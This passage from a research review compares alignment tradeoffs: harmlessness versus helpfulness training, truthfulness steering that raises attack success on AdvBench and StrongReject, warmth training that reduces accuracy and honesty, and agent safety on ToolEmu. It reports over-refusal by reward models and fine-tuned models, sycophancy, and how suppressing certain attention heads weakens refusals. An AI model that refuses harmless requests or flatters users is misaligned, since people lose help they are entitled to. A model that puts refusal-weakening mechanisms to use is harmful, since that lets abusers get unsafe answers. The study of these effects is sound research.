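| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
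| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% after helpfulness training, and the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% after harmlessness training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness did not decline. On UltraFeedback, the model improved further on each goal during training for the other.

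The comparison between HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF is the most informative, because the model, the training settings and the limit of 9,000 pairs per goal were the same. Harmlessness training alone produced a margin 15 times larger with one dataset than with the other. The effect of training for one goal on the other also changed sign. Helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin by 0.362 on HH-RLHF and raised it by 1.318 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.508 on HH-RLHF and raised it by 0.761 on PKU-SafeRLHF, although accuracy there rose by only 1.4 points. Whether training for one of these goals damages the other can therefore depend on the dataset.

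Bhandari and colleagues tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the test. Testing the HH-RLHF models on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the PKU-SafeRLHF models on HH-RLHF pairs, would show how much of the difference comes from each.

The damage on HH-RLHF also did not require the two sets of comparisons to contradict each other. Fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped, and the researchers found no pair of responses that the two sets ranked in opposite orders and little sign that the goals' gradients directly opposed each other. A model could in principle satisfy both sets, as the mixed reward models of Bai and colleagues nearly did, but training on one set alone does not optimize for the other.

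### How much of the asymmetry persistence removes

The percentage falls on HH-RLHF make the asymmetry look larger than it is. They treat a margin of zero, the original model's level, as the point at which everything has been lost. But harmlessness training alone takes the helpfulness margin down to −0.508, so a model that ends at 0.228 has kept more than the percentage suggests. Persistence uses that lower level as its baseline:

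persistence of harmlessness = (0.707 + 0.362) / (0.925 + 0.362) = 0.83

persistence of helpfulness = (0.228 + 0.508) / (0.731 + 0.508) = 0.59

Harmlessness kept 76% of its margin and helpfulness kept 31%, a gap of 45 points. Measured by persistence, the gap is 24 points. Harmlessness still persists more, but about half of the apparent asymmetry came from the choice of baseline.

For helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, the formula breaks down:

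(1.230 − 0.761) / (0.622 − 0.761) = 0.469 / −0.139 = −3.4

A negative value should mean that helpfulness ended below the level that harmlessness training alone gives, but here helpfulness ended well above that level. The formula assumes that training for a goal raises it more than training for the other goal does, and in this case harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin more than helpfulness training did. Plaut warned that persistence could become unstable if the first stage achieved little and left a small denominator, and here the denominator also has the wrong sign.

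Using accuracy avoids the problem, because helpfulness accuracy was higher after helpfulness training (67.3%) than after harmlessness training (51.4%). The next table applies the persistence formula to accuracy in the three datasets where the result is meaningful. It excludes UltraFeedback because honesty training alone raised instruction-following accuracy to 85.8%, slightly higher than instruction-following training did, so the denominator is negative again.

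| Dataset | Accuracy of each goal when trained alone | Persistence of each goal |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness 67.0%, helpfulness 66.1% | Harmlessness 0.78, helpfulness 0.62 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity 86.1%, coherence 66.0% | Verbosity 0.85, coherence 0.39 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness 95.6%, helpfulness 67.3% | Harmlessness 1.01, helpfulness 0.38 |

The goal that the model learned more strongly persisted better in all three datasets. The gap in persistence grew with the difference in strength, from 0.17 on HH-RLHF, where the two signals were almost equally strong, to 0.46 and 0.64 on the other two datasets. With 1,000 test pairs per goal, the standard error of the 0.17 gap is roughly 0.1, so the true gap could be close to zero.

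This pattern is the best quantitative support for the data view, but it rests on three comparisons with one model and one random seed. HelpSteer2 also had far fewer training steps than the other two (58 to 69 per stage, against about 281). And accuracy after training is a result of the training, so it isn't an independent measure of the strength of the data's signal.

A strong signal also seems to help a goal survive later training without necessarily making training for it more damaging to other goals. Signal strength therefore explains a goal's survival better than it explains one-directional tradeoffs, which are defined by the effects of training for one goal on another. Verbosity had a much stronger signal than coherence, yet training for verbosity barely affected coherence. Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF had the strongest signal in any of the three datasets, and training for it alone did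 not lower helpfulness accuracy.

### What reward models learn from the comparisons

A dataset may also train models toward something other than the goal it is named for. The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on HH-RLHF are an example. The harmlessness-trained models beat the helpfulness-trained models on several helpfulness tests, including the one described earlier. On the four adversarial sets from LLMBar, which penalise answers that look helpful but don't follow the instruction, the harmlessness-trained models picked the better response 64% to 74% of the time and the helpfulness-trained models 21% to 41%. The harmlessness-trained models also led on a test of staying on topic (37.3% against 20.6%), and slightly on tests of factual accuracy and precise instruction following.

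Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers, but the scores could also reflect a superficial preference for less impressive answers. Guessing on the LLMBar pairs would be right half the time, so a model that scores 21% consistently prefers the deceptive answer, which looks more impressive. A model with the opposite preference would score well on the same pairs without understanding them any better, and would do badly on ordinary pairs where the more impressive answer is better. The harmlessness-trained models fit this pattern, since they did far worse than chance on the easy AlpacaEval pairs.

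Results on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, support the same conclusion. The harmlessness-trained models chose correctly 98.7% of the time when refusal was the right response, but only 5.8% of the time when answering was right. They had learned to prefer refusals and hardly distinguished the requests that called for them. The helpfulness-trained models had the opposite bias (11.5% when refusal was right and 91.4% when answering was), while models trained on both kinds of comparison did reasonably well on both (86.1% and 63.9%). The conflict seen in the single-goal models is therefore largely between a bias toward refusing and a bias toward answering. All the models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger ones might learn subtler rules from the same data.

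### Predicting a conflict before training

If the data determine which goals conflict, researchers should be able to detect a conflict before training. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tests two measurements that take little compute. The first, the conflict rate, is the share of response pairs on which the two goals favour different responses. The second is the correlation between the two goals' scores on the starting model's own responses. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that one model can improve on both goals.

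They paired helpfulness with seven other qualities, training toward both more and less verbosity. For each pair, they used a version of DPO that combines two goals to train models, each with a different weight on helpfulness.

| Data | Goal paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both goals improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
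| HelpSteer | Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer | More verbosity | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer | Less verbosity | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The predictions worked well on HelpSteer, where people had rated the responses, but failed on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated them. High correlations in UltraFeedback suggested that the goals were compatible, but no model improved on both.

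Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used a similar measurement with more success. They checked how often two reward models rank the same pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree half the time. Helpfulness and harmlessness reward models agreed only 26% of the time, while two pairs of goals for summarising text agreed about 44%. For one of the summarisation pairs, even training a separate model for each weighting of the goals produced almost no tradeoff. The figure for helpfulness and harmlessness was nearly identical on HH-RLHF and another dataset, BeaverTails. This is some evidence of a stable conflict between these goals, although a reward model's scores also reflect the comparisons it was trained on.

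A more direct test is to vary the amount of conflict while keeping the goals fixed. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports that DPO's results got much worse as conflicts between preferences in the dataset increased, and that selecting which comparisons to train on kept the results stable. Tsoi and Dönmez similarly trained the second goal's reward model only on conflicting pairs. This changed the outcome but did not always produce a tradeoff, and the conflicting subset also differed in size and content.

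These measurements are all symmetric, so none of them can predict a one-directional tradeoff. If helpfulness and harmlessness disagree on 74% of pairs, that figure is the same in both directions. Developers can use the measurements to predict that two goals will compete, but not which one the tradeoff will damage more.

### Response length as a hidden third goal

The failure on UltraFeedback was closely related to answer length. The starting model's answers averaged 234 words. After training, the averages ranged from about 600 to 970 words, and most answers were repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez reran the same models with a setting that discourages repetition, the answers became 59% shorter on average, and both goals' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on a scale where the starting model had scored between 0.43 and 0.60. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed.

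At every weight, helpfulness and honesty now both improved over the starting model under the same setting, as did helpfulness and instruction following. Only truthfulness still declined. The apparent conflict therefore disappeared for two of the three pairs without any change to the trained models. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so the improvement could reflect better answers, the reward model's lower scores for repetitive answers, or both.

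Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback track length more closely than the human ratings in HelpSteer do. That might also explain part of the result that Bhandari and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. If longer answers get higher ratings for both honesty and instruction following, training on either teaches the model to prefer length, which raises both margins. Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses instead of generating new ones, so long, repetitive output could not lower their models' scores. The goals may be less compatible than the rising margins suggest. The dispute over warmth training is similarly about whether the intended trait or something else in the data caused the damage.

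Response length can reverse the sign of a measured change. After coherence training, the average verbosity margin fell by 6.7%. Bhandari and colleagues also computed the margin using the average log-probability per token, so that long responses do not count for more. By that measure, verbosity improved slightly on average, and it improved on 60.9% of pairs. The reference model cancels out in a comparison of two stages, so length is the most likely reason the two results differ.

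### Whether a strong signal belongs to the goal

An obvious objection to the data view is that the strength of a goal's signal may come from the goal itself. Refusing takes little skill because, as Bai and colleagues noted, a model only has to recognise harmful requests and can then give much the same reply to all of them, whereas helpfulness requires a different good answer to every request. Any reasonable harmlessness dataset might therefore have a stronger signal than any reasonable helpfulness dataset, in which case it would be misleading to blame the data.

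*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this view. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from training on refusals of harmful requests resembled one another and lay mostly in a few directions, while those from training on helpful answers were much more scattered. Similar gradients add up faster. A hundred gradients of length 1 that point the same way have a combined length of 100, but a hundred in unrelated directions have a combined length of about 10. Refusal examples can therefore move a model further than the same number of helpful examples. The refusal gradients also pushed the model toward refusing harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

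*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several directions in a model's internal activations that produce refusals, with separate clusters for unsafe requests and for requests that the model cannot fulfil or that lack detail. But pushing the model along any of them increased both correct refusals and over-refusals, which favours the objection.

Harmlessness training reached only 67.0% accuracy on HH-RLHF, barely above the 66.1% for helpfulness and far below the 95.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF. This is evidence against the idea that the simplicity of refusal guarantees a strong signal. The gap between the datasets is probably because many PKU-SafeRLHF pairs offer a plain choice between a refusal and an unsafe answer, whereas workers on HH-RLHF compared two replies in conversations they had deliberately made worse. Strong signals are also not unique to safety, since verbosity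 has one too, and length is about as simple a feature as a response can have.

The objection is therefore right about refusal but weaker for harmlessness in general. The signal for harmlessness is strong and simple when the harmless answers in the data are refusals. If developers instead rewarded explaining the danger or offering a safe alternative, the answers would vary more and the signal would probably be weaker and less uniform. Developers can choose between these kinds of data, but most practical datasets will include many refusals, so some difference in strength may be hard to avoid. A strong refusal signal also doesn't have to damage helpfulness. Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal while preserving safety by changing how the model learned from the harmless requests it tended to refuse, while leaving the refusal examples unchanged.

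A decisive experiment would make the two signals equally strong. Researchers could mislabel some of the PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness pairs until training on them raised accuracy only as much as helpfulness training does, then train in both orders and compare persistence. If harmlessness still persisted much better, the cause would be the goal or the shape of its loss. If the gap closed, as the nearly equal signals in HH-RLHF suggest it might, the data view would explain most of the difference in persistence.

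## Honesty, warmth and harmlessness: does the asymmetry survive a control

Any further training changes a model in ways unrelated to its goal. If a model becomes less accurate after training for warmth, the warmth may be responsible, or the new conversations may have done the same damage in any tone. A matched control can separate these causes. Researchers train a second copy of the model in the same way on the same material, but without the push toward goal A. The damage that belongs to A is then

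score on B after training for A − score on B after matched neutral training

A tradeoff is one-directional only if this difference is clearly negative for A's effect on B and close to zero for B's effect on A. The main studies of truthfulness and refusals, and of warmth and accuracy, have measured it in one direction at most.

### When truthfulness weakens refusals

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, report that making a model more truthful also makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. They first tested two existing methods that alter a model's activations while it answers. Inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens attention heads associated with true answers. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. TruthX uses a small separate network to find a "truthful" direction and pushes the activations along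 it. Both methods raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score, but they also raised its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, on two sets of such requests, AdvBench and StrongReject.

The researchers then built a simpler tool by training a minimal adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a single direction that leads toward false answers. Pushing the activations the opposite way should make the model more truthful.

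| Push away from false answers | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The tradeoff is very uneven across strengths. Up to strength 2, accuracy rose by 1.2 points and attack success on AdvBench by 1.4. Between strengths 2 and 4, accuracy rose by another 7.4 points and attack success by another 66.5.

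Strong steering may simply disrupt the model. The matched control would be equally strong steering in an unrelated direction, but Mahmoud and colleagues compare their results only with the unsteered model. Some of the harmful answers they print begin with broken phrases such as "I'm't excited", which suggests that the steering damaged more than the model's ability to refuse. It may also have made the model more willing to answer any question. In one of their examples, the original model declines a sensitive question about crime, while the "truthful" version gives official-looking rates of 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000, whose repeating digits look invented.

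### Shared attention heads and the repair

To find a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much less likely the wrong and right answers became:

influence of a head = fall in log-probability of the wrong answer − fall in log-probability of the right answer

A positive value means the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the procedure on harmful requests, with a refusal and a harmful reply as the two options. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, and the push toward truthfulness weakened both effects. When they suppressed the top 20 overlapping heads in the original model, attack success rose substantially.

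This is good evidence that these heads help produce refusals, but the researchers had selected them partly for that reason. Suppressing 20 refusal heads with no link to false answers might do the same. They also found the refusal heads using 157 requests on which the steering had already succeeded, which favours heads that the steering affects. As with the neurons shared by fairness and privacy, an overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why damage would occur in only one direction.

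The researchers proposed a repair that separates the two functions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, each ideally with a single meaning. They selected the features that mattered for refusals but not for wrong answers. At each step of later fine-tuning, they removed the part of the gradient in the space spanned by those features, so that training would not change the model's refusals.

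They tested the repair on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on commonsense questions. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised attack success on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9% and lowered the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 34.8% to 33.2%. With the repair, the figures were 0.6% and 36.5%. AdvBench has only about 500 requests, so the difference in attack success between fine-tuning with and without the repair is roughly a dozen answers.

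A harder test added harmful examples to the training data, equal to 10% of the original dataset. Attacks then succeeded 55.2% of the time after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 40.0% when the researchers protected randomly chosen features, and 4.0% when they protected the refusal features. The random features are a proper matched control, and the result is strong evidence that training can improve a task without weakening refusals. However, the repair was tested on fine-tuning for commonsense questions, and nobody has shown that it removes the damage from truthfulness steering.

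### Does safety training damage truthfulness?

Mahmoud and colleagues tested only how truthfulness affects refusals. An early and often cited study of the reverse effect is *More RLHF, More Trust?* by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024). They trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then applied either DPO or PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell by an average of 25% of its starting value.

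This is weak evidence that harmlessness training damages truthfulness. The data mixed harmlessness with helpfulness, and Li and colleagues did not train on either alone. Most of the drop in truthfulness came during the imitation stage, and ordinary fine-tuning damage could plausibly explain it. The training barely reduced toxicity, although the models got better at recognising immoral acts, missing about 40% of them instead of 57%. The models are also several generations old.

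A safety-trained model can also give users less true information by refusing to answer. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared 26 models on questions about different cultures. Base models rarely refused, while most of the aligned models refused sensitive questions more often than less sensitive ones. But on the sensitive questions they answered, base models had an average accuracy score of 0.48, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 for models after the various stages of alignment training, so the knowledge had evidently survived. Some of the improvement may be a selection effect, since a model that declines the hardest questions looks more accurate on the rest.

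*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a two-way test. For each of two starting models, the researchers used DPO to train separate copies for honesty and for harmlessness. Their honesty test, HaluEval-Wild, checks for made-up facts, so it measures truthfulness. SaladBench measures safety, and OR-Bench measures over-refusal, with higher scores for models that refuse fewer harmless requests.

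| Model and training goal | Truthfulness | Safety | Avoiding over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, honesty | 53.5 → 54.7 | 91.2 → 92.2 | 27.0 → 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmlessness | 53.5 → 53.3 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 27.0 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B, honesty | 62.2 → 65.2 | 78.1 → 84.0 | 74.7 → 60.8 |
| Mistral-7B, harmlessness | 62.2 → 59.0 | 78.1 → 85.4 | 74.7 → 69.5 |

In Mistral, honesty training improved safety by 5.9 points, nearly as much as harmlessness training did, while harmlessness training lowered truthfulness by 3.2 points. If this is a one-directional tradeoff, it runs the opposite way from the one Mahmoud and colleagues describe. In Llama, neither kind of training clearly harmed the other goal.

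Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other. They reach this conclusion by averaging safety and over-refusal into one harmlessness score, which honesty training lowered because the models refused more harmless requests. Some of the safety gain may also come from the models refusing more requests of every kind, including harmful ones. The study reports no error ranges and has no neutral control.

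The two studies may disagree because they changed the models differently. Preference data for honesty can reward caution, such as admitting ignorance or correcting a false assumption, whereas the steering seems to have pushed the model toward giving a substantive answer. Nobody has shown that truthfulness and refusals form a one-directional tradeoff. Mahmoud and colleagues tested only one direction, and in the best two-way test, the pattern differed from model to model.

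### Warmth and the cold control

Researchers have studied warmth and accuracy more thoroughly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* in *Nature* in April 2026. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and used GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

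Wrong answers rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, the same as in the 2025 preprint. The rise was 8.6 points on medical exam questions (MedQA), 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

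Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so they were about as harmless by this measure. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics also stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points.

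The journal version adds GPT-4o to the two models in the cold-style control, which trains models on direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. This training again did little or no harm, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of test conditions.

The resulting asymmetry is between two directions of one trait, not between two goals. The cold control is also not a neutral baseline:

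change in the warm model = effect of further training + effect of warmth

change in the cold model = effect of further training + effect of coldness

Subtracting the cold-trained model's result from the warm-trained model's removes the effect of further training but does not separate the effect of warmth from that of coldness. If concise, direct replies make a model more accurate, cold training could hide damage caused by fine-tuning. This is plausible because Llama-70B did improve after cold training. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker still because cold training was unstable at the learning-rate multiplier used for warm training. The researchers reduced it from 0.25 to 0.1, and gentler training would be expected to do less damage in any style.

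### The tone-neutral control

Shi and colleagues added the missing baseline in October 2026. They rebuilt the dataset from the same public source, enlarging it to 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on two main versions of it. One version kept the original replies, and the other used replies rewritten with the warmth instructions of Ibrahim and colleagues. The next table averages their results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the three accuracy tests that both studies used.

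| Model | Change after neutral training | Change after warm training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Average | −6.3 points | −5.9 points |

Warm training reduced accuracy about as much as it did in the original study, but neutral training reduced it just as much. Each test had 500 to 790 questions, so gaps of up to about three points between the columns could be due to chance. In these models, the accuracy loss caused by warmth itself is therefore close to zero on average.

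This control is also flawed because the neutral replies are the originals, whereas a language model rewrote the warm ones. The rewriting could have tidied or corrected some of the older replies, and that improvement would hide harm caused by warmth. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's score fell from 39% to 25% after neutral training but rose to 41% after warm training. The rewriting may explain this difference, since it is hard to see why warmth alone would protect arithmetic.

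The two studies also differ in ways that could explain their disagreement.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 (open models) | 0.00002 |
| Models | Five, from 8B to GPT-4o | Three, all about 8B |
| Control | Cold rewriting, three models | Original replies, three models |
| Answers on the shared accuracy tests | Free text, graded by GPT-4o | Multiple choice or exact match |

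Shi and colleagues showed their models nearly five times as many conversations in total as the *Nature* study did, at twice the learning rate. As expected, this heavier training did more general damage. Their neutral training lowered DeepSeek's GSM8K score from 82% to 55%, while the warm models in the *Nature* study did about as well as the originals on the same test. Fine-tuning damage may therefore account for the losses in Shi and colleagues' study but only a small part of those in the *Nature* study.

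The answer format also affects the results. In the *Nature* study, warm models made more errors in free-text answers but mostly kept their scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leaves little room for a model to soften a correction or go along with a user's mistake. Their exact-match scoring on TriviaQA can instead overstate errors by penalising a correct answer for chatty wording.

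Their test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, was also inconclusive. The original models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, so warmth could not make them much worse. The neutral control therefore shows that fine-tuning itself can cause damage that looks like an effect of warmth, but it does not rule out the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found in conversation.

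### Warmth without fine-tuning

Instructing a model to be warm avoids fine-tuning damage because its weights stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models and found smaller, less consistent losses of accuracy than after fine-tuning. But when users stated false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and up to 12 in Llama-70B.

Shi and colleagues' own prompting results are also evidence that fine-tuning is not the only cause. They gave two models the same warmth instructions and compared the results with those from a plain prompt that ruled out emotional language. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA. GPT-4o mini lost only 1.1 and 2.4 points on these tests, but fell from 73.2% to 62.0% on TriviaQA. The warmth instructions were much longer than the plain prompt, which may have distracted Llama, the smaller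 model, or changed how it laid out its reasoning. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, which warmth is unlikely to have caused. However, a shorter prompt that asked for extreme compassion also lowered Llama's TruthfulQA score, to 67.7%, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

The same experiment is also a rough test of the reverse effect. Under a prompt to put accuracy first and be warm where appropriate, empathy in replies to counselling questions rose from 3.67 to 3.79 on a five-point scale for GPT-4o mini and from 3.47 to 3.78 for Llama. The models did not become colder, but they were also asked for some warmth, which the baseline prompt had forbidden. A fair test would ask for accuracy alone and use a baseline prompt with no instructions about tone.

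### Honesty after warm training

The evidence from Shi and colleagues on honesty, as distinct from accuracy, is less favourable to warmth than the title of their paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, implies. They built a second dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests, from mathematics to counselling, and had GPT-4o write warm replies to all of them. Training on these data left most accuracy scores nearly unchanged, but honesty fell in all three models on MASK, which compares a model's answers with and without pressure.

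| Model | MASK before training | After warm training | After training with a tone suited to each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 (−0.23) | 0.42 (−0.08) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 (−0.09) | 0.51 (+0.20) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 (−0.13) | 0.62 (−0.06) |

For the last column, GPT-4o again wrote the replies to the same user prompts, but in a direct, firm, professional or warm tone depending on the task. Every model scored lower with warm training than with this mix of tones. This is moderately good evidence that uniform warmth damages honesty, since neither the topics nor the author of the replies can explain the difference. But the test has only 125 questions, so a change of about 12 points in one model could be chance.

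The column is not a neutral control either, because the firm replies included examples that corrected users' mistakes, and those may have taught honesty directly. No model was trained on the same prompts with plain replies. The larger set of shared conversations did have a neutral version, and there the warm models scored 2 to 15 points higher on MASK than the neutral ones. So whether warmth appears to raise or lower honesty depends on the data and the control.

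MASK also overlaps with harmlessness, because it often pressures models by asking for disinformation, such as a persuasive article "proving" that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that refuses has not contradicted its beliefs, so a drop in measured honesty may partly mean that the model has become more willing to write disinformation. General refusals do not seem to have weakened much. After the same warm training, the share of safe responses on a separate safety test rose by 6 points in Llama and fell by 4 in Qwen and 1 in DeepSeek. Studies that treat honesty and harmlessness as separate goals should still report MASK refusals separately, because otherwise the two scores will partly measure the same behaviour.

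Shi and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement learning experiment in which they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points and those on TruthfulQA and GSM8K did not change. This was a single run, and there was no comparison run that rewarded something unrelated, so we can't tell whether the changes came from rewarding empathy or from further training in general.

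### The experiment that would decide

Settling the dispute over warmth requires a neutral version of the training data that differs from the warm one only in tone. One model should rewrite every reply in the 1,617 conversations in warm, cold and neutral styles, with the same instructions to preserve content. Researchers would then train the original five models on each version with identical settings and several random seeds. The tests should use free-text answers, with and without a false belief from the user, because the *Nature* study found its largest effects there.

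If the warm models lose accuracy and the neutral ones do not, the warmth training is the cause. If both lose the same amount, fine-tuning itself is the cause. Repeating the experiment with 15,870 conversations would show whether the result depends on the amount of training, as the differences between the studies suggest it might.

A control of this kind is practical. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used one to check whether training on emotional reactions to various situations changes the beliefs a model expresses. Training on the same situations with the same method, but with the emotion removed from the replies, did not produce the same shift in beliefs.

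Even a clear result would show only that warmth harms accuracy. To test for a one-directional tradeoff, researchers would also have to train the same models for accuracy, on correct answers in a neutral tone, and measure how warm they remain. The two kinds of training would need to produce similar gains in their target goals, since a small improvement in accuracy might leave warmth intact only because the model barely changed. The same design would work for truthfulness and refusals if researchers used one training method for both goals and scored over-refusal separately, so that a model could not appear safer just by refusing more of everything.

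## Safety and helpfulness: which training survives the other

Experiments have given mixed results on whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. In a study of AI agents, most of the safety gain remained. In studies of chat models, safety usually declines, even when the later training data are harmless. But the two kinds of study use different definitions of safety and start from different models.

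### Agents that learn to ask first

Plaut measured persistence with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Another language model simulates the tools, so mistakes have no real consequences. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that a careless agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B found the patient's latest order, guessed a dose of 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote the order. It scored 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked the user to confirm the drug and supply the dose, and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

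To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 existing models and model variants on every task. Two evaluator models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each of the 3,888 attempts from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The benchmark's original instructions for judging helpfulness also rewarded safety, so Plaut removed every mention of safety from them. Two attempts at the same task could form a DPO pair if their scores differed by at least 2.

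Plaut then trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi-4. Each was trained for safety alone, for helpfulness alone, for one and then the other in both orders, and for both at once. Half the tasks were used for training and half for testing, with three random splits. Whichever evaluator supplied the training scores, the other graded the results, so a model could not do well just by learning one evaluator's quirks.

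The table gives the average test scores over the four models and both evaluators at β = 0.05, the setting that let the models drift further from their reference.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
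| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

The next table gives the average persistence, where 1 means that the whole gain survived, with the range across the four models in brackets.

| Setting | Persistence of safety | Persistence of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 0.84 (0.76 to 0.93) | 0.11 (−0.12 to 0.40) |
| β = 0.1 | 0.84 (0.64 to 1.05) | 0.04 (−0.21 to 0.27) |

Safety persisted better than helpfulness in every model at both settings, and the 95% intervals for the two figures never overlapped within a model. Repeating the experiment with more trainable weights gave similar averages for safety (0.80 and 0.92). Swapping the evaluators' roles had a larger effect. Based on the average scores, safety appears to have persisted fully when GPT-5 mini supplied the training scores and Qwen3-32B graded the results, but only about 70% of it persisted when the roles were reversed.

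### Was the helpfulness training too weak?

Plaut warns that safety may have persisted only because the helpfulness training was ineffective in general. Plaut doubts this explanation but has not ruled it out, and the scores give it considerable support. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness almost unchanged, at 2.21 compared with 2.22 before. Safety training lowered helpfulness to 1.48, leaving plenty of room for improvement, but subsequent helpfulness training recovered only 0.14 points. A shortage of data probably does not explain this, since the helpfulness and safety datasets were similar in size, at roughly 10,000 to 13,000 pairs each.

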